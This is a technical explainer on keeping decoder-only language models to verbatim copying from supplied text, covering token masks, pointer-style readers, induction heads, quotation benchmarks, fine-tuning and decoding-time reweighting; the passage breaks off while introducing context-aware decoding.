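# Can decoder-only language models be kept to copying from supplied text? Constrained decoding and its limits

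## What it means for a language model to copy

A decoder-only language model is a neural network that continues a piece of text one small unit at a time. It treats the prompt and its own output as a single sequence and predicts each next unit from those before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, name GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral as examples.

People often give a decoder-only language model a document and ask for an answer in the document's own words, such as a clause from a contract or a dose from a clinical guideline. The document is called the context. A span is an unbroken stretch of the context, an output is verbatim if it matches some span character for character, and an extractive answer consists of one or more spans and nothing else. A decoder-only model copies by writing the words out again, unlike a word processor, so its output may differ from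 the source.

A passage of two sentences is enough to show most of what can happen:

> The bridge opened in 1932. In May 1931 its deck was joined.

Suppose the question is when the bridge opened. "It opened in 1932" is a good reply, and it is faithful, meaning that the context as a whole supports it. It is not verbatim, though, because the word "It" does not appear in the passage. "May 1931" is verbatim but wrong, because it is the date of a different event. "1932" is both verbatim and right. "May 1932" is more troublesome, because both words appear in the passage but the whole string does not.

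### How the model writes

The units are tokens: words, pieces of words, punctuation marks. A typical vocabulary runs to tens of thousands of them, according to Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. At each step the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score, its logit, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With ℓ(v) for the logit of token v, the formula is

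P(v) = exp(ℓ(v)) / Σ exp(ℓ(w)), where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary.

Jurafsky and Martin work this through for a toy vocabulary of four tokens, where logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. In the bridge example, these could be the probabilities of "It", "1932", "May" and "1931", in that order, as the first token of the answer. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it writes "It", and after that first token the answer can no longer be verbatim. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it picks "It" 44% of the time and "1931" 8% of the time.

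The chosen token joins the sequence, and the network computes new logits for the next one. This repeats until the sequence reaches a length limit or the model produces a special end token. Developers append this token to the training examples, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, so the model learns to predict the end of a text much as it predicts a word. The probability of a complete answer therefore includes the probability of stopping. For "May 1931", it is the probability of "May", times that of "1931" after "May", times that of the end token after "May 1931".

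Users can make the draw less random by lowering the temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.1, the top token's probability in the textbook example rises to 0.95 and the bottom two round to 0. The third token still has a probability of about 16 in a million, because the exponential of a finite number is never zero. Aboulalaâ points out that lowering the temperature shrinks the tail of improbable tokens without removing it, and that the tail matters over a long text. If implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token output is almost certain to include one. A model in the middle of a quotation presumably puts much less than 3% on wrong continuations, but even at one chance in a thousand per token, a 200-token quotation goes wrong about 18% of the time.

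Greedy decoding removes random sampling, but the most probable token may still differ from the one in the source. In *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) describe how language models tend to "fix" text while copying it, correcting typos, changing capitalization and even repairing factually wrong sentences. They trace the difficulty to the architecture. A generative model has no explicit way to refer to a place in its input, so it has to generate the text again, and the result may not match.

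### Pointing instead of writing

Older extractive question-answering systems did not have this problem. They predicted where the answer started and ended in the supplied text, and software copied out the words between those two points, so the systems did not write any text themselves.

The best-known version comes from Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*. BERT is an encoder, a network that reads a whole text in both directions and returns a vector for each token. To make it answer questions, Devlin and colleagues added just two learned vectors, S for "start" and E for "end". The dot product of S with the vector Tᵢ of token i, followed by a softmax over the positions in the passage, gives the probability that the answer starts at i. E does the same for the end. The score of the span from i to j is

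S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ,

and the reader returns the span with the highest score, provided that j is not before i.

If each word and each full stop counts as one token, the bridge passage has 14 positions, so it has 105 spans. "1932" is the pair (5, 5) and "May 1931" is the pair (8, 9). "It opened in 1932" corresponds to no pair, so the reader cannot return it. A decoder-only model with a vocabulary of 50,000 has around 3 × 10²³ possible five-token outputs, and only a handful of them are in the passage.

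A reader of this kind still needs a way to return nothing, since some passages do not contain the answer. Devlin and colleagues represented "no answer" as a span that starts and ends on a marker at the front of the input. Their reader returned a span from the passage only when the span's score exceeded the marker's by a margin tuned on separate data.

The reader predicts two boundaries rather than a list of words, and this difference matters. *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer* (2016) tested both approaches. Its "sequence" model picked passage positions one at a time, and they did not have to be adjacent, so a model of that type could assemble "May 1932". Its "boundary" model predicted only the start and end of the answer. The sequence model scored 54.4% on exact match, the share of outputs identical to the reference answer, and a boundary model of the same size scored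 61.1%. Some of that gain may come from having fewer predictions to get wrong.

Whether a model points to an answer in the text or writes one out depends more on its output layer than on the network underneath. *Choose Your QA Model Wisely* (2022) compared a reader that writes with a reader that points, both built on the same pretrained model, T5. Researchers still train readers that point. For example, *Improving Answer Extraction in Context-based Question Answering Systems Using LLMs* (2026) fine-tunes encoders to predict an answer's start and end positions.

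Decoder-only models are nonetheless now used for much of this work, because they tend to give better answers. *Causal Connections* (Gautam, Hamotskyi and Hänig, 2026) reports results from a contest on causes and effects in financial reports. On the English questions, its fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini scored 4.81 out of 5, while its BERT model, which labelled each token as inside or outside the answer, scored 3.98. However, a language model graded the answers for adequacy, so the scores are little evidence of whether the answers were verbatim.

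*How Optimal is Greedy Decoding for Extractive Question Answering?* (Castel, Ram and colleagues, 2022) measured how often the answers of T5, an encoder-decoder model, occurred in the supplied passage. On SQuAD, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia passages, only 33.1% of greedy outputs did so when the model had no training on the task. Sixteen training examples raised the share to 87.4%, and the full training set raised it to 99.5%. T5 is old and small, and current models copy far better without any such training. But even a rate of 99.5% doesn't guarantee copying, whereas a model that answers by selecting a start and end position in the passage always copies, even if it was trained badly.

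### Token masks

A token mask brings some of that certainty to a model that writes. Before each token, software works out the set A of tokens that a rule allows next. It then leaves the logits of those tokens alone and sets all the others to minus infinity. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, write the mask as something added to the logits:

m(v) = 0 if v is in A, and −∞ if it is not

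q(v) = exp(ℓ(v) + m(v)) / Σ exp(ℓ(w) + m(w))

Here q is the new probability. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so a forbidden token has zero probability at any temperature. The probabilities of the allowed tokens sum to one and keep the same proportions as before.

Constrained decoding is generation under a token mask. The mask can enforce a format, such as valid JSON, or a span constraint, which allows only tokens that keep the output a span of the context.

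In the bridge example, a span constraint forbids "It". The probabilities of the other three candidates rise from 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 to 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15, and greedy decoding now writes "1932". The mask did not affect the choice between the two years, because "1932" was about four times as probable as "1931" both before and after masking. If the logits of the two years had been swapped, greedy decoding with the same mask would have written "1931".

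Prompting, fine-tuning and reweighting can encourage a model to copy by changing its logits. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) distinguishes these methods, which change how probable a continuation is, from a mask, which removes it. Two common sampling settings also remove tokens, and software can implement both with the same minus infinity. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Neither helps with copying, because both keep whichever token the model already ranks highest, which in the bridge example is "It".

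They can even make the mask fail. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) states that a mask works only if at least one allowed token has a probability above zero at every step. Otherwise the denominator is zero and no token can be drawn. The softmax alone meets this condition as long as A is not empty. But if a top-k filter with k = 1 runs before the mask, the filter removes every token except "It", the mask removes "It", and no token is left to generate.

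The end token needs a rule as well. Alpay and Senturk allow it only where the output so far is complete, and they prove that every output that ends with this token then obeys the grammar. An output that reaches the length limit first has no such guarantee, so a JSON object may lack its closing bracket. A copied span that is cut short is still verbatim, but it may be of little use, as with "The bridge opened in".

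Verbatim copying is defined by characters, but the mask works on tokens. The same characters can correspond to different tokens in different places, so a rule that compares tokens instead of characters can reject a correct copy. Sun, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Tokenization Consistency Matters for Generative Models on Extractive NLP Tasks*, give the example of "1912", which is one token after a space and two tokens, "19" and "12", when it stands alone. With the tokenizer of BART, another model with an encoder and a decoder, 96.1% of the SQuAD training answers became token sequences that did not occur in the tokenized passage. With T5's tokenizer, the figure was 5.0%.

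### Three separate questions

Is the output verbatim? A string search settles this, and no one has to understand the passage.

A span can be verbatim and still be the wrong answer to the question, as "May 1931" is. To measure correctness, researchers compare the output with a reference answer. Exact match is a strict comparison, under which "in 1932" fails against a reference of "1932". Castel and colleagues looked at a sample of cases in which the most probable span was the reference answer but greedy decoding had produced something else. The greedy output was still correct in 48.1% of them. Often it was a correct answer that did not appear verbatim in the passage, such as "60%" where the passage had "sixty percent".

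When a system quotes a source as evidence for a claim, the quotation can be copied exactly and still not support the claim. Suppose the system claims "The bridge opened in 1931" and quotes "In May 1931 its deck was joined." A string search would find the quotation in the source, but it is not evidence that the bridge opened that year. A span can also contain the right answer but be too short to support it. "1932" answers the question of when the bridge opened, but a reader who wants to check that answer needs "The bridge opened in 1932".

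Recent evaluations assess these questions separately. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), people and a language model rate whether a citation is relevant and supports its claim, while measures of textual overlap show how verbatim the evidence is. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical answers, the quotations are verbatim and a language model judges whether each one supports its claim. The judge may use only the quotation as evidence, and its verdicts range from fully supported to contradicted. The bridge passage's first sentence would only partially support the claim "The bridge opened in 1932, a year after its deck was joined" under those rules.

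A span constraint settles whether the output is verbatim but leaves the other two questions open. The guarantees in *Decode-Time Grammars* cover what the decoder can emit, "not what the model prefers", and they do not cover whether the content is correct. Older readers that answer by pointing to text have the same limit. Such a reader can only return text from the bridge passage, but it can still return the wrong answer, "May 1931".

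## How well models quote when they are only asked to

A model with no token mask can still copy long passages, because training gives it attention heads that repeat text. At each position, an attention head assigns a weight to every earlier token and passes information forward from the tokens with the most weight. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) described induction heads, a kind of attention head that copies. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that came next, and raises that token's logit.

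To do this, it relies on another head in an earlier layer, which adds information to each token about the token before it. Suppose a model is quoting the second sentence of the bridge passage and has written "In May". In the passage, "1931" carries the information that "May" came before it, so the induction head gives "1931" most of its weight and raises its logit. After the model writes "1931", the same thing happens with "its", and then with "deck". This works for any tokens, including random ones. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) tracked the two kinds of head as they formed in a small model. At training step 120, no head did either job. By step 200, the heads in the first layer attended to the previous token, those in the next layer were induction heads, and the model's error had dropped.

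An induction head can fail to single out the right continuation when a phrase is repeated. If the passage also contained the sentence "In May 1930 its towers were finished", the words "In May" would have two possible continuations, and the head would make both years more likely. Something else in the model would then have to favor the right one.

Larger models also have a second way to copy. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, studied four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters and found heads that copy the meaning of a whole word instead of its next token. When they disabled the heads that copy token by token, the models could no longer repeat lists of random tokens, but they could still repeat lists of English words. When they disabled the heads that copy meaning, translation and finding synonyms suffered, while verbatim copying did not. (The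 pattern was less clear in Pythia, the model with the least training data.)

When models copied whole sentences or code with token-copying heads disabled, they relied on meaning and changed the wording. Llama 2, with 32 of these heads disabled, turned "my comments to his lines" into "my comments on his lines" and dropped the phrase "not without pleasure". Llama 3 rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. Intact models copied both passages correctly. But they use token-copying and meaning-copying heads together, which is probably part of why models "fix" text as they copy it.

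### Answering from the context or from memory

Facts that a model memorized in training can also compete with the context. Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, looked for the parts of a model that produce each kind of answer. They built two sets of 1,000 questions. In the first, they replaced the answer in the context with a plausible alternative, so that the Space Needle was in New York instead of Seattle. A model that answers "New York" must have taken it from the context. In the second, they replaced the answer with something meaningless, such as a dash, so that the model would ignore the context and answer "Seattle" from memory.

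They then ran each model twice, once on the normal prompt and once on a prompt with the relevant words changed. They copied the output of one component, such as an attention head, from the second run into the first, and scored the component as one minus the probability that remained on the answer. They combined the highest-scoring components into a circuit, the part of the network most responsible for the answer.

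The circuit for answering from the context consisted of about 10 attention heads. Interfering with them reduced the answer's average probability to below 5%. Answering from memory involved more than 30 heads and depended more on the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. The two circuits overlapped little. Disabling the context circuit also sharply reduced accuracy on three standard question-answering datasets, so the result was not limited to the artificial questions.

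Basu and colleagues could even switch a model from answering from memory to using the context. When they increased the context circuit's attention to the altered answer, the model used the context for 92% of the questions it had previously answered from memory.

One attention head in the context circuit attended almost entirely to the words of the answer, and the researchers built an attribution method, AttnAttrib, on it. For each token of the answer, AttnAttrib finds the context sentence that gets the most attention from this head. It then ranks these sentences and returns the top ones as the source. The method requires no extra run of the model, and it identified sources more accurately than asking the model to name them or searching for the most similar sentence.

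The head kept attending to the altered answer in the context even when the model answered from memory, so the model had located the text but wrote something else. When Basu and colleagues added the sentences found by AttnAttrib to the prompt, the accuracy of extractive answers improved by up to 9% on Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B. This is a useful gain for small models, but adding the sentences does not enforce copying.

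### Early measurements

The decoder-only models of 2023 and 2024 were poor at quoting. In *Exploring Language Model Generalization in Low-Resource Extractive QA*, Sengupta, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested several of them on question answering without training them for the task. On SQuAD, 70% of Gemma's answers occurred verbatim in the passage, compared with 29% for Platypus, 9% for Falcon and 1% for Mistral. Gemma copied most often but scored only 10.8% on exact match, while Platypus scored 23.6%. Results were worse on specialist texts, and on legal contracts every model scored zero on exact match.

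These results understate what the models could do. The prompt contained the context, the question and the word "Answer", with no request to quote, and any words a model added around a correct span counted against it.

In a second test, Sengupta and colleagues explicitly told the models to copy the context and the question exactly, using 100 examples from each of three datasets. On SQuAD, Falcon reproduced 26 of the passages, Gemma 22, Platypus 3 and Mistral none. Gemma reproduced 82 of the questions, which average about 60 characters, compared with nearly 800 for the passages. On film plots of almost 4,000 characters, the best model reproduced 7. When the question came before the passage, Gemma reproduced 1 SQuAD passage instead of 22.

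The researchers also tried GPT-4 on one biomedical question. It found nearly the right span but ended it with a period where the source had a comma.

### Quoting clinical guidelines

Newer models copy far better than older ones. The most detailed evidence comes from *Verifiable by Construction*, the September 2026 study of clinical answers, which tested fourteen models from six companies on 222 questions. GPT-4o mini wrote the questions, three for each of 74 subsections from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. In each set, one question asked for a fact, one described an invented patient, and one asked how to discuss the options with a patient.

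A language model selected the relevant guideline sections once for each question, so all fourteen models answered from the same text. The prompt told them to write two or three short sentences and to follow every claim with a citation that contained a short passage copied from the source. Nothing enforced this. The researchers then checked the answers in four stages:

1. Software split each answer into sentences, and a language model picked out those that made a checkable clinical claim.
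2. Software checked whether each claim had a citation.
3. Software searched for the quotation in the cited section.
4. A language model judged how much of the claim the quotation supported.

The search in the third stage ignored differences in capitalization, spacing and types of dash, and it allowed an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation. The first column of figures below gives a stricter measure, the share of all quotations that matched the source character for character. The other columns give the share of all claims that passed each stage.

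| Model | Exact quotations (%) | Claims with a citation (%) | With a verbatim quotation (%) | At least partly supported (%) | Fully supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.0 | 98.5 | 97.6 | 97.4 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 98.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 66.8 |
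| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.5 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 96.1 | 60.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94.6 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 59.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 95.0 | 94.5 | 93.6 | 36.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 90.0 | 92.1 | 90.2 | 88.5 | 36.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.4 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.8 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 61.7 | 66.1 | 55.2 | 50.7 | 21.1 |
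| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.8 | 49.6 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 |

The best models hardly ever miscopied. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote 682 quotations, and every one matched its source exactly. A model that miscopied 0.4% of its quotations would still get all 682 right about one time in fifteen. Gemini's quotations were also short, averaging fewer than 200 characters.

Claude Haiku 4.5 fully supported only 24.9% of its claims. The researchers attribute this largely to quotations that were not verbatim, and 31% of its quotations failed even the lenient search. But the breakdown by stage suggests that other failures contributed too. Out of every 100 claims, about 25 had no citation, another 18 had a citation but no verbatim quotation, and another 32 had a verbatim quotation that did not fully support them. The model also tended to put quoted text directly into its answers, so fewer than half of its sentences counted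 as claims.

Claude Opus 5 attached a verbatim quotation to 98.0% of its claims but fully supported only 37.1%, usually because the claim contained a detail that the quotation lacked. In one answer, it advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but its quotation mentioned only the aspirin and the dose. Long sentences explain some of this, since they contain more to support. But even among cited claims of under 25 words, it fully supported only 59%, compared with 81% for GPT-5.4.

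The missing evidence was usually available. The researchers had a language model search the sections each model had read for text that would complete the support. They then checked that this text was verbatim. With these additions, the share of fully supported claims rose from 37.1% to 85.1% for Claude Opus 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5 it rose only to 38.6%, because so many of its claims started without a usable quotation.

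The prompt was also partly responsible, because it asked for a short passage. When the researchers instead asked for a passage that supported every point of the claim, the quotations became 27% longer and the share of fully supported claims rose for thirteen of the fourteen models. Claude Opus 5 reached 54.0%. Longer quotations may have made copying a little harder for some models. GPT-5 mini lost about 1% of its claims at the verbatim stage under the original prompt and about 5% under the new one.

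The results on whether quotations appear in the source are reliable because the search is mechanical. The results on whether quotations support the claims are less certain because a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged them. It agreed with two human annotators on 91% and 89% of a sample of 70 cases. A stricter judge, Grok 4.3, lowered the share of cited claims that were fully supported from 77% to 64% for GPT-5.4 and from 38% to 30% for Claude Opus 5. Repeat runs also changed the results by several points. Despite these differences, there is still a gap between how often models copy accurately and how often the copied text supports their claims. The questions also favoured the models, since the researchers wrote them from the guidelines and knew the answers were there. Models may do worse when the source does not contain what they need.

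### Edits to existing code

Many coding assistants also depend on exact copying because they edit files by search and replace. The model writes out the existing lines and then the new ones, and software looks for the existing lines in the file. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) counts an edit as a failure if the software finds no match or more than one.

Failure rates for these edits are a poor measure of miscopying. Sweep's *Decreasing agentic code editing failures with output normalization*, which describes the company's own coding tool, reports an overall failure rate of 10%. Some of these failures happened because the file had changed after the model read it. Others happened because the editing software deletes spaces at the ends of lines when it saves a file. Claude models often write such spaces, so a model could repeat its own earlier code exactly and still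 fail to match the saved version.

An edit can fail even when its search text is copied perfectly, because that text may occur more than once in the file. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) tested 97 edits derived from known correct solutions, so no model could have miscopied anything. Eleven failed, all for this reason.

Comparisons between edit formats measure programming skill as well as copying. In the benchmark *Diff-XYZ* (2025), search-and-replace scores on one task ranged from 0 to 0.97 depending on the model. Cheng and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model to use several formats and measured how often the resulting code worked. Rewriting the whole program succeeded 57.1% of the time on average. A format that located each change by repeating at least three lines of context around it reached 54.4%, and one that repeated as little as possible reached 45.7%. Formats that located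 changes by line number did worst, at 14.1% to 37.7%, even when the researchers numbered the lines in the input. This small model identified places in the file more reliably by copying a few lines than by giving line numbers.

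## Training and reweighting: making copying likelier without enforcing it

Developers who want more reliable quotation than prompting provides can change the model's probabilities, either in advance by training the model on copied text or during generation by adjusting the scores at each step. Unlike a token mask, neither approach rules out any token.

### Fine-tuning on extractive answers

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on examples of one task. In each extraction example, the prompt contains an instruction, a passage and a question. The target is the span that answers the question, followed by the end token. For the bridge passage, the target would be "1932" and then the end token.

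The loss for an example measures how improbable the model finds the target. With yₜ for the target's token number t, it is

L = − Σ log P(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where the sum runs over the tokens of the target.

The model in the bridge example gives "1932" a probability of 0.33, so the loss on that token is 1.11. Training adjusts the network to reduce this loss. It pushes the target token's logit up by 1 − P and every other token's logit down by P, where P is that token's probability. So "1932" is pushed up by 0.67, while "It" is pushed down by 0.44, "May" by 0.15 and "1931" by 0.08. After many such steps, the probability of "1932" might reach 0.99, but never 1. The loss would then be only 0.01, and the pushes on the logits would be small.

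The loss compares the output with the target, never with the passage, so training would run just as smoothly if the target were "It opened in 1932". A fine-tuned model copies because all its targets happened to be spans of the passage, and copying predicts them well. The loss also doesn't distinguish between kinds of error, and pushes "It" down more than "1931" only because "It" was more probable. With other targets, the same loss can train a model to make long exact copies or to decline to answer.

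Ai, Hui and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Pre-Trained Generative Language Models with Question Attended Span Extraction*, added a second task that does refer to the passage. During fine-tuning, a small extra module, QASE, takes the model's internal vector for each passage token and relates it to the average vector of the question. It then predicts whether the token belongs to the answer. The total loss is

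L = L(writing) + β · L(span),

with β set to 1. After training, Ai and colleagues discard the module, and the model writes its answers in the usual way. The span task can influence how the model represents the passage, but it has no say in which tokens come out.

The benefit varied widely. On SQuAD, exact match rose from 36.7% to 37.2% for Llama 2 and from 27.9% to 37.3% for Alpaca, an early model derived from Llama. On Quoref, where questions depend on working out what pronouns and names refer to, Llama 2 rose from 45.5% to 54.3%. On MultiSpanQA, where answers have several spans, Llama 2 gained less than a point and Alpaca lost half a point.

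The low starting scores make these gains hard to interpret. Flan-T5-Small, an encoder-decoder model about one-ninetieth the size of Llama 2, scored 77.3% on SQuAD after fine-tuning without the module. The decoder-only models may have been badly trained. If so, better training would also have fixed the problem that the module made up for. The largest Flan-T5 model gained only one point from the module, and a plainer version of the module lowered that model's F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, from 90.7 to 87.9.

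In the 2026 contest on causes and effects in financial reports, Gautam and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 examples in English, Spanish or both. They also tried few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples into the prompt. For each test question, they picked the training examples closest in meaning. Twenty examples worked best, and with more, the models sometimes invented content.

Fine-tuning mattered less than the choice of model. GPT-4.1 mini scored 4.81 out of 5 on the English questions after training in both languages, and 4.76 after training on English examples alone. Without fine-tuning, GPT-5.2 scored 4.76 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 4.70. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored only 4.02 after fine-tuning, below the much smaller BART at 4.12. Most remaining errors were in passages with nested or competing causes, where the models picked the wrong pair.

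### Rewarding copied text

Preference training works from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. A common version is direct preference optimization, or DPO. Let π be the probability of a whole response under the model in training, and π₀ its probability under the original model. The loss for a preferred response y₊ and a rejected response y₋ is

L = −log σ( β log [π(y₊) / π₀(y₊)] − β log [π(y₋) / π₀(y₋)] ),

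where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the preferred response twice as probable and the rejected one half as probable, the loss falls to 0.51 with β at 0.3.

Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, used DPO to reward only quotation. They sampled several answers to each question from Llama 2, scored each by the share of its 25-character strings that appear in Wikipedia, and trained the model to prefer high-scoring answers over lower-scoring ones of similar length. Training raised the average share on new questions from 34.9% to 54.5%, while similarity to the reference answers, measured by shared wording, rose only from 22.4 to 24.2. Without training, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 sampled answers gave an average share of 50.4%. The model quoted Wikipedia from memory, with no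 passage in the prompt, so the experiment provides little evidence about accuracy on supplied text. It does show that rewarding quotation can increase it substantially while changing the answers only slightly.

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, applied the idea to supplied text, and claimed much more for it. Their method, CopyPasteLLM, starts from two measures of how much an answer copies. Software goes through the answer from left to right. At each point it finds the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the context, records it as a fragment, and continues after it. With |A| for the length of the answer and |f| for the length of a fragment,

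coverage κ = (1/|A|) Σ |f|

density δ = (1/|A|) Σ |f|²

Coverage is the share of the answer that lies inside some fragment. Density gives extra weight to long fragments. For the bridge passage, counting words as tokens, they come out as follows:

| Answer | Fragments | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932 | the whole answer | 1 | 5 |
| It opened in 1932 | "opened in 1932" | 0.75 | 2.25 |
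| May 1931 | the whole answer | 1 | 2 |
| May 1932 | "May", "1932" | 1 | 1 |

The answer "May 1932" has perfect coverage although it is neither verbatim nor true. Density shows that its two words were not together in the source, but it also rises with the length of the answer, and it ranks the wrong answer "May 1931" above the correct answer "1932", which scores 1.

Long and colleagues computed both measures on RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which annotators marked words the context does not support. They used 839 questions, each answered by six models. The models that copied more had fewer marked words, and they took this as evidence that copying reduces hallucination.

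The correlation only weakly supports that. It comes from six models that differ in many ways besides how often they copy, and a better model might both quote more and invent less. Part of the correlation is also nearly automatic, because annotators will seldom mark a word as unsupported when it sits in a long passage copied from the source.

To produce answers that copy heavily, the researchers wrote three prompting schemes:

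- CP-Order has the model extract relevant sentences and then put them in a sensible order.
- CP-Link does the same but lets the model add linking sentences of up to 15 words.
- CP-Refine has one prompt write an answer and another review it for copying, relevance and fluency, for up to five rounds.

Software checks the extracted sentences against the context but accepts 95% similarity, so even CP-Order does not guarantee a verbatim copy. With DeepSeek-V3, the average faithfulness score was 71.9 for a plain instruction to answer from the context, 80.5 for CP-Link, 88.9 for CP-Refine and 91.0 for CP-Order. These scores come from two automatic checkers that test whether the context supports the text. A sentence copied from the context nearly always passes, whether or not it answers the question.

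### Whether copying explains the gain

The training stage used 365 questions with their contexts. For each question, DeepSeek-V3 wrote up to six responses: three with the copying schemes and three with ordinary prompts, one of which left out the context. After filtering, a language model compared the remaining responses in pairs and ranked them by how badly they distorted the context. The response that distorted it least became the preferred response and was paired with each of the others as the rejected response, which gave about five pairs per question for DPO.

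Long and colleagues tested the result on FaithEval, a set of multiple-choice science questions whose passages support a false answer. An answer is marked correct if it follows the passage, even when that contradicts the model's own knowledge, and GPT-4o scores only 47.5%. Llama-3-8B reached 92.8% after the copy-paste training. The next best method, Context-DPO, reached 80.2% with the same base model and 18,000 training examples.

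This is a large gain from very little data, but the accuracy test involved no copying, since the models were prompted to reply with a single letter. A second measure, the hit rate, was based on whether a longer written response contained the reference answer. On that measure the two methods scored almost the same, at 37.2% and 36.7%.

The training data also favored CopyPasteLLM on this benchmark. Of the 365 training questions, 241 came from FaithEval, and the researchers tested on FaithEval's remaining 759. Context-DPO was trained on a different benchmark, ConFiQA, where it beat CopyPasteLLM with Llama-3-8B by 5 to 8 points on each of three subsets. But CopyPasteLLM's training also taught the models something general about following a passage. They scored between 81% and 87% on ConFiQA without having seen any of its questions, while a plain instruction to use the context scored between 37%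 and 53%. The training also improved results on passages that were true.

The model may have learned to finish with the answer that the passage supports, rather than to copy. For 349 of the 365 questions, the researchers knew the correct answer and appended it to the preferred response. They appended wrong answers to the other responses from the copying schemes. Those rejected responses had also copied heavily, so the final answer was one of the clearest differences between them and the preferred response. A model could lower its loss on such pairs by learning to get that answer right.

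Long and colleagues tested two parts of their training method with Llama 3.1 8B on ConFiQA. When they left the copying schemes out of the training data, accuracy was lower than with the full method on all three subsets, so copied text seems to help. When they kept the copied responses but did not append answers, accuracy fell much further, often to about the level of the untrained model. The trained model still often mentioned the right answer in its reasoning but did not select it at the end.

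The researchers also compared the models' internal vectors before and after training. Vectors associated with words from memory changed, while those associated with words from the context hardly did. The researchers infer that training made the models rely less on memory without changing how they handled the context. If so, rewarding correct answers might have had the same effect as rewarding copied ones.

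The training made Llama-3-8B copy more. In longer responses, its median coverage was 0.84, compared with 0.63 for Context-DPO, and its median density was 10.5, compared with 4.2. In a typical response, about a sixth of the tokens still came from outside the context.

### Mixing in a copy distribution

Software can also change the probabilities while the model writes, without any training. One approach builds a second probability distribution that covers only tokens in the context, and mixes the two:

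P(v) = λ · P_model(v) + (1 − λ) · P_copy(v)

The idea goes back to pointer-generator networks, a 2017 design for summarization. In those networks, a word's copy probability, P_copy, is the sum of the attention weights on all the places where it occurs in the source. The network learns during training how to set λ at each step.

In the bridge example, suppose P_copy gives 0.7 to "1932", 0.2 to "May" and 0.1 to "1931". With λ at 0.8, the probability of "It" falls from 0.44 to 0.35 and that of "1932" rises from 0.33 to 0.40, so greedy decoding writes "1932". Sampling would still pick "It" about a third of the time. Even with λ at zero, the output need not be a span, because each token may come from a different place in the passage. For example, the mixture can produce "1932" after "May".

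*CoCoLex* (Santosh, Elkhayat and colleagues, 2025) adapted the mixture to decoder-only models and legal text. The method needs no training. It stores the model's internal vector at each position in the context, together with the token that came next. At each step of the answer, it compares the current vector with the stored ones. The closer a stored vector is, the more copy probability the token stored with it receives. This resembles what an induction head does, but it happens outside the network and feeds directly into the output.

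CoCoLex sets λ from the model's uncertainty. With H for the entropy of the model's distribution, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens, and |V| for the size of the vocabulary,

λ = exp(−H / log |V|).

A confident model has low entropy, so λ is close to 1 and the model writes freely. The entropy can never exceed log |V|, so λ never falls below exp(−1), or 0.37. Every token outside the context therefore keeps at least 37% of its original probability, however uncertain the model is. In practice it usually keeps far more. If the four probabilities in the bridge example belonged to a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, λ would be 0.89 and "It" would still come out ahead, at 0.39 to 0.37. (CoCoLex also averages λ over recent steps, to avoid sudden changes.)

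Santosh and colleagues report that CoCoLex beat earlier decoding methods on five legal data sets, especially for long answers. But Long and colleagues found that with Llama-3-8B, its responses had a median coverage of 0.99 and a median density of 50, which means that they reproduced long stretches of the context. Small pushes toward copying presumably add up, because each copied token makes it easier for the model's own induction heads to continue the copy. Long and colleagues also found that the copied text often lacked the right answer. On the simplest ConFiQA questions, the responses contained it 37% to 57% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 84% to 91% for a plain instruction.

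### Amplifying the effect of the context

Context-aware decoding, or CAD, takes a different route. At each step the model scores the next token twice, once with the passage in the prompt and once without it. CAD then exaggerates the difference:

ℓ′(v) = (1 + α) · ℓ_with(v) − α · ℓ_without(v)

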